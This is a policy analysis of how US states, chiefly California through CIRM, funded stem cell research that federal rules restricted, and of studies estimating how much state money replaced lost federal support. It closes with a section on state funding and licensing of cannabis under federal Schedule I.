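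A funding limit raises the cost of the research it excludes. This added cost largely disappeared in 2009, except for scientists who derive new stem cell lines.

Federal grants normally come with ethical rules, and the states had to replace those as well as the money. *Responsible Oversight of Human Stem Cell Research* (Lomax, Hall and Lo, 2007) describes the legally binding standards that CIRM wrote for the research it funded. Because each state wrote its own rules, scientists collaborating across state lines had to satisfy several sets at once. The Harvard Stem Cell Institute noted that the states had formed an alliance to reduce this problem.

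### Conflicts of interest and promised cures

In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, reviewed CIRM and warned about conflicts of interest. KFF Health News' *Last Decade’s Culture Wars Drove Some States To Fund Stem Cell Research* reports that most of CIRM's grants had gone to institutions with a member on its board. The agency's supporters replied that this was unavoidable, because a programme that spends only in California will fund the state's leading universities, and Proposition 71 put those universities on the board. Members often recused themselves from decisions on grants to their own institutions.

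CIRM later tightened its voting rules, which can leave decisions to a minority of the board. In September 2026 the board considered a $12 million trial, by Stanford University and the University of California, San Francisco, of a prenatal treatment for Fanconi anaemia, a rare inherited disease. Scientific reviewers had scored the proposal 90 out of 100. Jensen (2026), in *New Era at the $12 Billion California Stem Cell Agency*, reports that only 11 of the 35 members were free to vote, and that they rejected it by nine votes to one, with one abstention. CIRM's staff had argued, perhaps rightly, that scientific merit alone was no longer a sufficient reason to fund a trial.

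Most of the board members whom Proposition 71 chose for their knowledge now cannot take part in funding decisions, because of rules meant to stop them from voting money to their own employers. The 70 percent vote required in both houses of the legislature, which kept politicians away from the money, also kept them from cutting the number of seats for grant recipients.

The author of a ballot measure can choose who benefits from it, and California's voters have since approved a more extreme example. Proposition 38, which passed in November 2026 by 54 percent to 46, allows up to $8.4 billion of bonds for research on the immune system and reserves half for a single institute that meets very specific criteria. *Institute likely to get $4 billion from Prop. 38 has no CEO* (Zinshteyn, 2026) found only one institute that met them. The institute's main funder, the billionaire Gary Michelson, wrote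 the measure and was by far the measure's largest donor. The institute had three workers in September. Proposition 38 wasn't a response to a federal restriction, so it isn't counter-funding, but a state could use the same design for counter-funding.

The other complaint was that the campaign for Proposition 71 had promised too much. Campaigners had suggested that the research could yield cures for Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer. More than a decade later, the Center for Genetics and Society credited the program with over 750 grants, a dozen research buildings, roughly 2,000 papers, more than 2,400 young scientists trained, and about 30 projects that included clinical trials. This is a respectable record for a research agency, and much of the early money went to basic science because the field was so young, but voters in 2004 had heard about possible cures.

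In March 2026, 21 years after the vote, CIRM (2026) celebrated what it called the first FDA-approved therapy it had funded. Supporters had credited the agency in 2020 with a part in two approved blood cancer treatments. The new therapy, made by Rocket Pharmaceuticals, treats a rare inherited immune disorder with the patient's own blood stem cells and uses no embryonic cells.

The lack of cures hardly matters for judging whether a federal restriction held, since that depends on whether the research continued. It matters more for whether voters will pay a second time. In *Human embryonic stem cell research and Proposition 71*, Burgin (2016) drew on interviews from 2008 and 2009 in California and Congress and concluded that, given the Bush policy, the states' actions had on balance benefited the country, despite the flaws in California's programme.

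### What the other states did

Several states wanted to compete with California, but none came close to its budget. Johnson and Williams found that states acted to stop scientists and companies from moving away. According to *Embryonic stem cell research, justice, and the problem of unequal biological access* (2008), state officials often stressed jobs and prestige as well as treatments. BioEdge's *Maryland Joins Embryonic Stem Cell Club* reported that most Republican legislators in Maryland opposed a programme of $15 million in grants, but that the Republican governor, Robert Ehrlich, strongly supported it, partly because he feared losing the state's best scientists.

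| State | Commitment | Where the money came from | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | $600 million over 11 years, from 2007 | State budget | Ended in the early 2020s |
| Connecticut | $100 million over ten years, from 2005 | State budget, then tobacco settlement money | Grants began in 2006 and continued into the next decade |
| Maryland | $15 million in 2006, later $9 million to $12 million a year | Annual budget | Survived |
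| Illinois | About $15 million in 2005 and 2006 | Health department budget | Faded after its first rounds |
| New Jersey | $10 million at first, with a $450 million bond to follow | State budget; voters refused the bond | Grants ended around 2010 |
| Massachusetts | Part of a $1 billion life sciences package, from 2008 | Bonds, tax breaks and state budget | State stem cell bank closed in 2012 |

New Jersey's plans for stem cell research depended heavily on one vote. According to *Follow the Money* (2005), the legislature approved $150 million that year to build a stem cell institute, and the state planned to ask voters in November for another $230 million for research. The vote was delayed until November 2007. By then the bond had grown to $450 million, and voters rejected it by about 53 percent to 47. The state was already deep in debt, and supporters had far less campaign money than Klein.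 New Jersey never built the institute. The Harvard Stem Cell Institute took the state's reversal as evidence that state research money is more vulnerable to hard times than federal money.

Illinois legislators considered a new surcharge on elective cosmetic surgery, which they hoped would raise $1 billion over ten years. The plan failed, and in 2005 Governor Rod Blagojevich instead took $10 million from the health department's budget by executive order, then added $5 million the following year. Such an order is quick, but it can redirect only money the legislature has already provided for a loosely similar purpose.

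New York planned to spend $600 million, but a legislature cannot bind its successors to a spending plan. The programme lasted more than a decade, well beyond the end of the Bush limit, and lost its funding when the pandemic strained the state's budget. Maryland's much smaller programme also depended on an annual vote, but it cost so little that no governor had much to gain by ending it. Only a bond gave a state both a large sum and some certainty. Two states asked voters to approve a bond solely for stem cell research, and voters in one of them rejected it.

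Massachusetts was late to fund stem cell research. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Embryonic stem cell research divides states* (2007) reported that Governor Deval Patrick had asked legislators in May of that year to start funding it. The money came in 2008 as part of a package for the life sciences industry, and some of it went into a public bank of stem cell lines. Nine months later, Obama's order made federal money available for newer lines, and the state bank lost much of its purpose.

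The Bush policy gave states a reason to set up these agencies, but most of the programmes continued after the federal restriction ended in 2009. KFF Health News counted at least seven states that still offered money or other incentives in about 2015. Minnesota started a $50 million programme in 2014. By then scientists could make cells much like embryonic ones from ordinary skin cells, which removed much of the controversy, and states were funding regenerative medicine to create jobs and support local universities.

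### The second vote, and CIRM in 2026

CIRM's founders planned to award $300 million a year for ten years. The money lasted about 15 years because there were few stem cell laboratories to fund in the early years, according to The Scientist's *Stem Cell Funding Agency CIRM Is Nearly Out of Funds*. On 1 July 2019 the agency stopped taking applications for new projects, and by October it had $132 million left.

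Klein went back to the voters in November 2020 with Proposition 14, a measure to issue another $5.5 billion in bonds. It passed with 51.09 percent of the vote, a margin of about 366,000 votes out of 16.8 million, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 14, Stem Cell Research Institute Bond Initiative (2020)*. Supporters raised $19.7 million, including $8.1 million from Klein, and opponents raised $1,350.

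The vote was close despite this imbalance, probably mainly because the original argument no longer applied. In 2004 supporters could point to a federal limit. In 2020 several newspapers opposing the measure pointed out that Obama had lifted that limit 11 years earlier, and opponents noted in the official argument against it that NIH was spending $1.5 billion a year on the same type of research. The pandemic had also left the state short of money. Supporters talked about patients, trials and jobs, and won narrowly.

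Proposition 14 set aside $1.5 billion for diseases of the brain and nervous system, capped CIRM's operating costs at 7.5 percent of the bonds and enlarged the board from 29 members to 35. Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society objected that the measure did nothing about the built-in conflicts of interest. Repaying the new bonds will cost about $7.8 billion, bringing the total for Propositions 71 and 14 to nearly $14 billion.

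By the spring of 2026 CIRM had awarded $5.03 billion of the total of about $7.7 billion available for research, according to *FY 26-27 Research Budget* (Lewis, 2026). In June the board approved $662 million for the coming year, which CIRM (2026) described as the largest annual research budget in its history, at a time of uncertainty about federal research funding. The budget is an upper limit, and Lewis expected the agency to commit about $435 million of the $506 million budgeted for the previous year.

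The agency has also decided to make its money last longer. *Revised Research Budget Forecast* (Canet-Avilés, 2026) spreads about $3.05 billion over the years to 2032–33, two years longer than the earlier plan. Awards fall to $139 million in the final year. If the forecast is right, CIRM will close unless voters fund it a third time early in the 2030s.

If the federal government restricted stem cell research again, California could pay for the affected work within months because CIRM has survived, giving the state an agency, reviewers and bonds. It had none of these in 2001, and its response to the Bush announcement took four years. California wouldn't have the same advantage with a technology outside CIRM's remit.

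### SB 895: a response to wider cuts

California's newest proposal would build that kind of agency for science in general. In 2025 the Trump administration suspended or cancelled more than 1,000 research grants in the state, according to Zinshteyn's *Should California backfill science funding Trump cut?* (2026). The best-known case was unrelated to the subject of the research. In July 2025 the government froze nearly $600 million in grants to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), after accusing the university of tolerating antisemitism, using illegal affirmative action and letting "men" compete in women's sports, according to Daily Bruin's *Newsom signs UC-backed $7.5 billion research bond measure for 2028 ballot* (2026). UCLA's chancellor denied the allegations.

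State Senator Scott Wiener responded with Senate Bill 895 (SB 895), which began as a $23 billion bond, as The UCSD Guardian's *Sen. Wiener announces $23 billion bond to fund science research* (2026) reported in January. By May it was down to $12 billion, and the Senate passed it 29 to 9, according to his office's *Senate Passes Science Bond by Senator Wiener*. It then missed the deadline for the November 2026 ballot. Legislators cut it again, to $5 billion, before Wiener, the University of California and a union of graduate student workers negotiated it back up to $7.5 billion in August, about a third of the original sum. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September, and voters will decide on the bond in March 2028.

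The bond would pay for a new state foundation to award grants and loans, with $1 billion going to buildings at the state's public universities. Panels of scientists would judge the proposals. The foundation would also write rules to give the state a share of the profits from inventions it helped pay for, as KQED explains.

Counter-funding would be harder under SB 895 than it was under Proposition 71. CIRM had one subject, and the federal rule made clear which experiments had no other source of public money. The new foundation would have to choose among biomedicine, wildfires, climate, agriculture and more, while federal support for any of them might disappear or return from year to year. UCLA, for example, got most of its federal money back within about two months because a federal judge ordered the government to restore it.

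A bond cannot provide money that quickly. The vote in March 2028 will come 32 months after the UCLA freeze. CIRM made its first grants 17 months after the vote that created it, and at that pace the new foundation would make its first awards in August 2029, seven months after President Trump's term ends.

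## Measuring whether state money replaced federal money

Karmali, Jones and Levine (2010), in *Tracking and assessing the rise of state-funded stem cell research*, counted nearly 750 grants from six states between December 2005 and the end of 2009, worth about $1.3 billion, according to The Burrill Report. Replacement is the part of the withdrawn federal support, or of the lost research, that state money made up for, and it can be much smaller than the amount the states spent. Measuring it requires estimating how much research Americans would have done without President Bush's limit on federal funding.

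### What would have happened without the limit

Comparing American hESC research before and after the August 2001 funding limit doesn't help much, because there was so little before. Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick, in *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research*, note that 2002 was the first full year in which any federal money was available for hESC research, and that the whole world published 32 papers on it in 2003. Federal spending and American output both rose under the limit. But scientists lost the money they had expected to get for work on newer cell lines under the NIH guidelines of August 2000.

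Comparing the United States with other countries is better, but the American share of the world's papers was shrinking in other fields too as more countries invested in science. Moon and Cho (2014) found in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* that the American share of papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off individual genes, fell from 47 percent in 1998–2001 to 34 percent in 2006–2008, even though that research was not restricted. A falling share of stem cell papers might therefore have had nothing to do with federal policy.

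Researchers usually compare the restricted field with a similar unrestricted one and assume that the two would otherwise have developed alike, so the result depends on which field they choose. Most chose RNAi because Americans made its founding discovery in 1998, the same year as the hESC breakthrough, and it became popular just as quickly.

### An early fall and a recovery

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured how much later research built on early discoveries in hESC and RNAi. They started with 16 hESC papers that a June 2001 NIH report had listed as important and 51 early RNAi papers. They counted the papers citing these in each year from 1996 to 2007 and sorted the citing papers by the corresponding author's country.

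They then used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the early hESC papers drew 100 American and 100 foreign citations a year before the policy, and 75 American and 150 foreign ones after it. The ratio of American to foreign citations fell from 1 to 0.5. Suppose the same ratio for RNAi fell from 1 to 0.8 as other countries caught up. Without the policy, the hESC ratio should also have been about 0.8. Dividing 0.5 by 0.8 gives 0.625, so American hESC work is 37.5 percent below the expected level. The real calculation also allows for the age of each early paper and how often scientists cited it.

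Furman and colleagues found that American hESC work ran 35 to 40 percent below the expected level after the policy. The shortfall was 59 percent in 2002 and 2003 but 29 percent from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

Scientists at the 25 leading American research universities fell behind in 2002 and 2003 but then recovered almost completely. Those at other American institutions fell behind sooner and had not fully caught up by 2007. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001, while papers by Americans alone fell much further.

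The timing of the fall raises doubt about its cause. American work was already 51 percent below the expected level in 2001, although Bush didn't announce the policy until August and a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues attribute that year's fall to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, when NIH stopped reviewing applications, and accept that this uncertainty may have done more harm than the policy. But some of the 2001 papers must have come from projects that began before the election. American work was also 36 percent below the expected level in 1999, before federal policy changed. The numbers for these early years are small and noisy, so we can be more confident about the direction of the fall than its exact size.

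The estimated gap also depends on the comparison field. When Furman and colleagues compared hESC research with research on adult and animal stem cells, American hESC work was 36 percent below the expected level in 2002–2003 and about 5 percent above it in 2004–2007. They prefer RNAi as the comparison field because a scientist who could not get money for hESC research could easily switch to mouse cells. Such switching would have increased American work on adult and animal stem cells and made the gap look larger, but the gap was smaller than in the comparison with RNAi. The policy may also have discouraged related stem cell research, or Americans may have been unusually strong in RNAi.

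### Counts that show no lasting loss

In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015), Vakili, McGahan and colleagues searched Scopus, a large database of academic papers, and found 1,847 papers on hESC from 1999 to 2010. The United States produced 34 percent of them, the same as its share of papers on RNAi and more than its 29 percent share of papers on other stem cells. Vakili and colleagues concluded that the limit had no significant effect on total American hESC research, apart from a brief lag early in the decade.

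Ten other countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, had tight restrictions on the research, often legal bans on some or all of it. They produced 28 percent of the papers on other stem cells and 25 percent of those on RNAi, but only 11 percent of those on hESC. Some of that difference may reflect a reluctance to use embryos that would have existed without the laws. Even so, the contrast with the United States is large, and suggests that limiting national funding for research holds it back much less than outlawing it.

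Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, also found a steady American share, 41.2 percent in 2002–2006 and 41.6 percent in 2007–2011. They counted only experimental work with the cells and assigned each paper to one country. They objected to RNAi as a comparison because any competent molecular biology laboratory could take it up, whereas hESC research needed rare, delicate cells and people trained to grow them. That is a fair objection to comparing the two fields' growth rates, but a weaker one to comparing the American share of each. Their figures begin in 2002, after the fall that Furman and colleagues measured, and can't show whether the American share would have been higher without the limit.

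### Why the studies disagree

Furman and colleagues counted every paper that cited the early work, even if only as background, and their method misses research that started from later discoveries. Vakili and colleagues counted papers on the subject itself. Moon and Cho recall that in earlier studies, the United States seemed to fall behind when researchers counted papers citing the first hESC paper, but to keep its place when they counted papers on research that derived or used the cells.

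Furman and colleagues tested whether the American position in hESC research worsened after 2001 relative to RNAi, while Vakili and colleagues tested whether the American share of hESC papers over 12 years matched the American share of RNAi papers. Equal shares don't rule out a loss, because the United States, where the cells were first isolated, might otherwise have had a larger share in hESC research than in other fields.

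The period each study covers probably matters most. Only 42 of the 1,847 hESC papers that Vakili and colleagues counted worldwide were published in the first five years after the 1998 discovery. If Americans had published 20 more then, the American share for the whole period would have risen by less than one percentage point. A severe early setback therefore barely affects a 12-year total. It looks much worse in Furman and colleagues' average, which ends in 2007 and gives more weight to the bad years.

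Papers with authors in several countries also complicate the count. Vakili and colleagues credited such a paper to each country, so an American who moved an experiment to a partner's laboratory in Israel still added to the American count. This can't fully explain the steady American share, because Löser and colleagues credited each paper to only one country and still found a steady share.

The results are compatible with a drop in papers that was large in percentage terms but small in number and lasted only a few years. Opponents who wanted less of this research got a delay of perhaps three years. A delay at the start of a field may do more harm than the loss of papers alone, because the first laboratories train the people who staff later ones, but none of these studies measured that effect.

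### The research that the limit hit hardest

Deriving new cell lines was the only activity for which no American could get federal money. Moon and Cho sorted 993 human embryonic stem cell papers from 1998 to 2008 into three groups: derivation, differentiation (turning the cells into specialised tissue) and medical applications. The American share of derivation papers fell from 25 percent in 1998–2001 to 13.9 percent in 2002–2005, then rose to 27.3 percent in 2006–2008. Between the first two periods, the American share rose from 25 to 31.6 percent for differentiation and from 25 to 32.7 percent for medical applications. One would expect the share to fall only in the excluded work if the federal limit were the cause.

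These percentages rest on very few papers. Americans took part in two derivation papers in the first period, five in the second and 30 in the third. If their share of derivation papers had matched their share of hESC research in general, they would have had about 11 in the second period, so the shortfall was about six papers in four years. Moon and Cho identified derivation papers with search terms such as "in vitro fertilization" and "clone cells", so the counts could include papers that did not produce a new cell line.

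American scientists stayed active in derivation by collaborating with scientists abroad. Four of their five derivation papers in 2002–2005 had a foreign co-author, as did 20 of the 30 in 2006–2008. Over the whole period, 70 percent of American derivation papers had a foreign co-author, compared with 41 percent of American hESC papers in general and 23 percent of American RNAi papers. These co-authors tended to work in countries with looser rules than the United States.

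### What the state grants paid for

State money could replace federal money only if it funded work that federal money could not support, and much of it did not. According to Georgia Tech's *States Now Fund Majority of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, the share of grants that funded any hESC research was 97 percent in Connecticut, 75 percent in California, and 21 percent in New Jersey and New York. New York started late, when many scientists had turned to similar cells made from adult tissue.

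Even within hESC research, most state-funded work used old cell lines that NIH would have accepted. Karmali and colleagues found that fewer than a fifth of the grants in California and Connecticut, the two states that concentrated most on barred research, went to projects that were clearly ineligible for federal money. The true share may be higher, because the researchers could not always tell whether a project was ineligible. They suggested that scientists might have been unable to get newer lines or the patent rights to use them, might have moved on to other kinds of cells, or might have thought results from well-known lines would be more credible.

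Among scientists who received state money, 41 percent in California and 71 percent in Maryland had never had an NIH grant for stem cell research. Aaron Levine, one of the researchers, thought that state programmes had clearly drawn many scientists into the field, but wondered whether some had relabelled their existing work to qualify. Recruiting scientists enlarges the field, which may be a good use of state money, but it doesn't replace federal funding.

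In one case, state money successfully replaced federal money. Harvard scientists had used private money to derive a set of new lines, including HUES9, which turned easily into nerve cells. According to Owen-Smith and colleagues, a junior researcher with CIRM money built a project on HUES9 and published several prominent papers. When Obama lifted the Bush limit in 2009, the researcher hoped to continue with federal grants. But the donors' consent forms for the Harvard lines covered only diabetes research, and in December 2009 NIH restricted federal funding for the lines to work on type 1 diabetes. Lifting the Bush limit therefore did not move the project to federal funding, and the researcher considered leaving the field.

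### Whether state money caused the recovery

Vakili and colleagues suggest that state funds made up for at least part of the gap in federal funding. Comparing Furman and colleagues' yearly figures with the dates of the state programmes is a simple way to test that claim.

| Year | American hESC work, as a percentage of the expected level | State grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 89 | None |
| 2001 | 49 | None |
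| 2002 | 43 | None |
| 2003 | 40 | None |
| 2004 | 67 | None; California votes for Proposition 71 in November |
| 2005 | 74 | New Jersey awards the first in December |
| 2006 | 66 | CIRM awards its first in April |
| 2007 | 79 | California sells its first stem cell bonds in October |

State money did not start the recovery in American work, which rose from 40 percent of the expected level in 2003 to 74 percent in 2005, before any state grant could have led to a paper. Given the delay before publication, New Jersey's first grants could not have led to one until the middle of 2006. By 2005, Americans had already regained 34 of the 39 percentage points they would regain by 2007. The differences between 2005, 2006 and 2007 are well within the margin of error, so the last five points may be noise.

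California's 2002 law reassured researchers and sponsors without any state spending. It came early enough that it could have affected publications, but no study has measured whether it did.

Private money is a more likely explanation for the early recovery. Harvard began raising money from donors soon after the 2001 announcement, and its stem cell institute had about $50 million from them by 2006. The institute opened in 2004 and made its first grants in 2005, too late to explain the 2004 papers, but other private money was available sooner. The biotechnology company Geron had paid for some of the original Wisconsin research and continued to do so. Reason's *Do We Really Need the Feds?* reported that the Starr Foundation was giving $50 million over three years for hESC research. Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding roughly matched federal funding in the years after the announcement.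 Private funding would also explain why the leading universities recovered first, since they could attract donors most easily.

Federal money probably contributed to the recovery too. The government spent about $24 million on hESC research in 2005 and $88 million in fiscal 2008, all of it on eligible lines. Scientists who got the first grants in 2002 would have been publishing by 2003 or 2004, just as the recovery began. When a funding limit still allows some spending, that spending can account for part of a recovery, so not all of it should be credited to people working around the rule.

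### Where the research went

State money had a much clearer effect on where in the United States the research took place. Vakili and colleagues divided the states into those that began funding in 2005 or 2006, those that began in 2007 or 2008, and those that never did. Publication trends were similar in all three groups until about 2007. After that, publications rose steeply in the first group and fell in the states without funding, while the second group lost ground and recovered once its funding began.

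Vakili and colleagues placed Massachusetts among the early funders, but its legislature did not approve stem cell money until 2008. Massachusetts produced 12 percent of the publications, and many of its scientists had private support. Some of the growth that the study associates with early state funding therefore came from a state that had none. California, which produced 30 percent of the publications, is stronger evidence.

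Alberta and colleagues (2015) studied California more closely, along with Connecticut, Maryland and New York. According to Georgia Tech's *State funding boosts stem cell research in California, other states*, they compared each state's share of American papers on hESC and similar cells with its share in unrelated fields. In 2012–2013, 42 percent of American hESC papers had at least one author in California, compared with 18 percent of cancer papers. More than half of the Californian hESC papers acknowledged state money, as did about 67 percent of those from Connecticut, which had done very little of this research before 2006.

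In Maryland and New York, only about 3 percent of the papers acknowledged state money, and neither state did better in stem cells than in other fields. Levine considered this a possible success because both states had kept their place while California was spending so much. But it is hard to credit state money when so few papers acknowledge it, and both states had strong universities and might have kept their place without it.

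California's 42 percent share of American papers does not show how much state money replaced federal money. By 2012 the Bush limit, which had prompted the concentration of research in California, had been gone for three years, so federal money was available for most of the same work. A state can also raise its share by attracting scientists from other states, which adds nothing to the national total. This seems to have happened to some extent, since Vakili and colleagues found that publications fell in the states that did not pay. Moon and Cho found that the American share of the world's hESC papers hardly changed as state money arrived, rising from 29.7 percent in 2002–2005 to 30.8 percent in 2006–2008.

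Research also moved abroad. Countries with looser rules, such as Britain, Israel, China and South Korea, produced 54 percent of the hESC papers that Vakili and colleagues counted, compared with 43 percent of papers on other stem cells. Almost 30 percent of the American hESC papers had a foreign co-author. In hESC research, Americans worked with scientists in looser countries 3.9 times as often as with those in stricter ones, versus 1.5 times in the comparison fields. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in which some scientists in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance had given them a chance to make their mark.

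A scientist at a leading university could find a donor or a partner in Israel, and a scientist in California could eventually get a state grant. Scientists at less wealthy universities in states without a programme had fewer options, and the studies find the most lasting loss in this group.

### A calculation to reuse

Four steps give a rough estimate of how much state money has offset a federal restriction. The stem cell figures are good enough for a worked example.

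Measuring replacement starts with defining the restricted activity as narrowly as possible, because broad labels make replacement look much larger than it was. The federal restrictions covered deriving new hESC lines and studying lines derived after 9 August 2001, not all stem cell or hESC research. Wayne State University's *State private sources fund most stem cell research* (2007) reported an estimate that states had provided $3.3 billion for stem cell programmes and private foundations $1.7 billion. Most of the state money was to come from bonds that California had promised but not yet sold. Fossett acknowledged in *Who's funding stem cell research*, a summary of the same research, that much of the money was still unspent and, in some cases, unapproved.

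The next step is to estimate how much of the money states have awarded went to that activity. Six states awarded about $1.25 billion in just over four years, including over $1 billion from California, according to FRC Blog's *States Fund Majority of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2010). If a fifth of the $1.25 billion went to work clearly barred from federal support, a larger share than Karmali and colleagues found, that would be $250 million, or about $61 million a year.

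The replacement rate is the states' spending divided by what the federal government would have spent without the limit, which nobody knows. If NIH would have spent as much on the barred lines in 2008 as it did on the eligible ones, $88 million, the states replaced about 69 percent of the withheld money. If it would have spent twice as much, they replaced about 35 percent.

The third step is to estimate the lost activity by comparison with an unrestricted field. Furman and colleagues used RNAi as the comparison and estimated that American stem cell work in 2003 was 60 percent below the expected level.

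The last step is to subtract what other sources contributed. Few papers list all their funding, so publication dates are the easiest guide. Any recovery in the field's output before state-funded work could be published must have come from private donors, foreign partners or the remaining federal grants, so only later gains could be due to the states.

| Part of the 60-point loss | Points | Share of the loss |
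|---|---|---|
| Regained by 2005, before any state-funded paper | 34 | 57 percent |
| Regained between 2005 and 2007, at most due to state money | 5 | 8 percent |
| Still missing in 2007 | 21 | 35 percent |

By this measure, state money had replaced no more than 8 percent of the lost work by 2007. It may have covered over half of the missing money a year later, but by then scientists had recovered most of the lost work in other ways. The timing of state money is therefore as important as the amount when judging whether a restriction will hold.

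The estimate of 8 percent depends on what private donors would have done if the states had stayed out. For *Stepping Into and Out of the Void*, Weinryb and Bubela (2015) interviewed 83 people at more than 50 organisations that had funded the research in California, Sweden and South Korea. A representative of one American charity described its role as "the stop gap". Others said they had cut back when public money arrived because their grants no longer made much difference. If those donors would otherwise have kept giving, part of the state money replaced private money, and 8 percent is too high. But Weinryb and Bubela also found that donors can withdraw as quickly as they arrived when progress disappoints them. If a quarter of the work regained by 2005 depended on donors who were about to lose interest, and the states took it over, the states' share rises to about 22 percent of the loss.

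The calculation also uses a broad measure of research, since Furman and colleagues counted work on eligible and barred lines together. Moon and Cho's papers on derivation provide a check on the barred work alone. If Americans had produced the same share of derivation papers as of hESC research in general, they would have had about 34 in 2006–2008. They had 30, of which 20 had foreign co-authors. If the foreign partners did the barred part of the work in those 20, state and private money together account for the other ten, or 29 percent of the expected number. The states' part would be smaller still, because private donors paid for some of the ten.

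The third step can be repeated with adult and animal stem cells, instead of RNAi, as the comparison field. By this comparison, American work was 36 percent below the expected level in 2002–2003 but showed no loss on average over 2004–2007. The two comparisons give different estimates of the loss, but in both, most of the recovery took place without state money.

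## Paying for and licensing a drug that national law prohibits

States could fund stem cell research because it was legal. A state that wants to keep a prohibited drug in use has two options. It can pay for work that federal agencies have approved, or it can license people to do what federal law prohibits and hope that federal officers leave them alone. California did both with cannabis. Texas has chosen the first for ibogaine.

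### Schedule I and the permissions a trial needs

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. A drug belongs in Schedule I if it has a high potential for abuse, no currently accepted medical use in the United States, and no accepted safety even under medical supervision. Doctors cannot prescribe a Schedule I drug and pharmacies cannot stock it. Schedule I status also slows the trials that might establish an accepted medical use, which makes it harder for a drug to leave the schedule.

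Scientists can still give a Schedule I drug to volunteers, but they need several permissions. They must send the FDA an investigational new drug application (IND), which describes how the drug is made, what earlier studies found about its safety, and what the trial will do. The trial can begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. They must also register with the DEA, which checks how they will store the drug. The federal health department reviews their qualifications and the merit of the study, and an ethics committee must approve the plan. They also need a lawful supply, since buying the drug from a dealer or a state-licensed shop would be a federal crime.

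Cannabis research faced extra hurdles. From 1968 to 2021, the only lawful source of cannabis for American trials was a farm at the University of Mississippi under contract to the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), the NIH institute that mostly studies the harm drugs do. From 1999 to 2015, studies without federal funding also needed approval from a Public Health Service panel, a requirement that applied to no other Schedule I drug. Congress has since simplified the process through a cannabis research law in 2022 and a broader law on Schedule I research in 2025.

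A trial needs these permissions no matter who pays for it, so a state can replace a federal grant but not the IND, the registration or the supply.

### Cannabis trials at California's expense

Donald Abrams, a doctor at San Francisco General Hospital, spent much of the 1990s trying to test whether cannabis helped AIDS patients who were losing weight. NIDA refused to supply the cannabis, then agreed in 1997 after Abrams had redesigned the study to test whether cannabis interfered with HIV drugs.

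California's legislature created the Center for Medicinal Cannabis Research in 1999, and it opened at the University of California, San Diego, the following year. The state gave it nearly $9 million over its first decade, which paid for investigators, nurses, laboratory tests and a scientific review of proposals. The cannabis still came from Mississippi, and federal agencies still had to approve each trial.

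The Center funded studies that looked for a benefit from cannabis, the kind that Abrams had struggled to get approved. In a trial that Abrams published in 2007, 50 people with painful nerve damage from HIV smoked either cannabis or a placebo three times a day for five days. Pain fell by more than 30 percent in 52 percent of those who smoked cannabis and in 24 percent of those who smoked the placebo. Other trials found that cannabis relieved other kinds of nerve pain, and one with 30 multiple sclerosis patients found that it reduced muscle stiffness. When researchers pooled the controlled trials of inhaled cannabis for chronic nerve pain in 2015, they found only five, with 178 participants in total, and California had paid for four of them.

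The programme produced a lot of evidence for the money, although the trials were small and short, and many volunteers could probably tell whether they had been given cannabis or a placebo. The cannabis was also much weaker than what California's dispensaries were selling. The programme led to no FDA-approved medicine. Approval normally requires large trials of the product that a company intends to sell, and the Mississippi farm grew cannabis only for research. Few companies would pay for such trials of a plant that competitors could also grow.

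Later research money came from cannabis taxes. Proposition 64, which legalised recreational cannabis in California in 2016, set aside $2 million a year for the Center and $10 million a year for public universities to study the effects of legalisation. Much of the university work examines subjects such as teenage use, driving and prices. Scientists who observe people buying cannabis from a shop don't need a Schedule I registration, because they never handle the drug. State-funded observational studies therefore move much faster than state-funded trials.

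Colorado's experience shows how slow a trial can be. In 2014 the state awarded about $2 million, from fees that medical cannabis patients had paid, to a trial of cannabis for veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The FDA had cleared the study in 2011, but the Public Health Service did not approve it until 2014 and the DEA did not register it until 2016. When the first veteran took part in early 2017, Colorado's shops had been selling cannabis to any adult for three years. The results, published in 2021, covered 76 veterans, and none of the three types of cannabis tested did better than the placebo.

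### Shops that the federal government did not close

California's market began with Proposition 215, which passed in November 1996 with about 56 percent of the vote. It protected patients and their caregivers from state prosecution but had no provisions for shops. Dispensaries opened anyway, some cities tolerated them, and a 2003 law let patients grow cannabis collectively. Colorado licensed medical dispensaries in 2010 and opened the first recreational shops in January 2014. California didn't issue state licences until 2018.

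The Supreme Court had confirmed in the Raich case that all of this was a federal crime, but enforcing the ban depended on state and local police, whom Congress could not command because of the anti-commandeering rule. State and local officers have made about 99 of every 100 cannabis arrests in the United States, while the DEA has fewer than 5,000 special agents to cover all drugs nationwide. ABC News' *DEA approvals could bring big tax benefits for medical marijuana businesses* (2026) reports that the agency had received almost 8,000 applications for federal registration from medical cannabis businesses by the end of October 2026.

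The shortage of agents is only part of the explanation. In 2011 federal prosecutors in California sent letters to dispensaries' landlords, threatening to seize their buildings. This took hardly any agents, and hundreds of dispensaries closed. Dispensaries were easy to find and had landlords, so the federal government could probably have shut most of the visible market by continuing to send such letters. But much of the trade would have moved back to illegal dealers, whom only state police could have pursued in large numbers.

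The Justice Department chose not to keep up this enforcement. In a memo in October 2009, it had told prosecutors not to focus on patients and caregivers who clearly complied with state medical cannabis laws. In a second memo, in June 2011, it warned that this did not cover large commercial growers, and the letters to landlords followed. In August 2013, after Colorado and Washington had legalised recreational use, it issued a third memo listing eight federal priorities, such as keeping cannabis from children, criminal gangs and other states. Prosecutors would generally leave the market to a state that regulated it strictly enough to serve those priorities.

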